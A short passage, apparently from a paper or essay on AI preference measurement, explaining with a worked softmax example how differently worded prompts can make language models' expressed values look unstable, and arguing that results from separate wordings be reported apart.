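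Changes in format can have similar effects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural values language models express are highly unstable when the presentation of the questions changes. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time with one wording and 30 per cent of the time with another that means the same. The softmax rule with β = 1 gives a mild preference for x of 0.41 from the average of 60 per cent, but a strong preference for x of 2.20 from the first wording and a preference for y of 0.85 from the second. An observer should therefore report the two results separately instead of treating the difference between them as noise.
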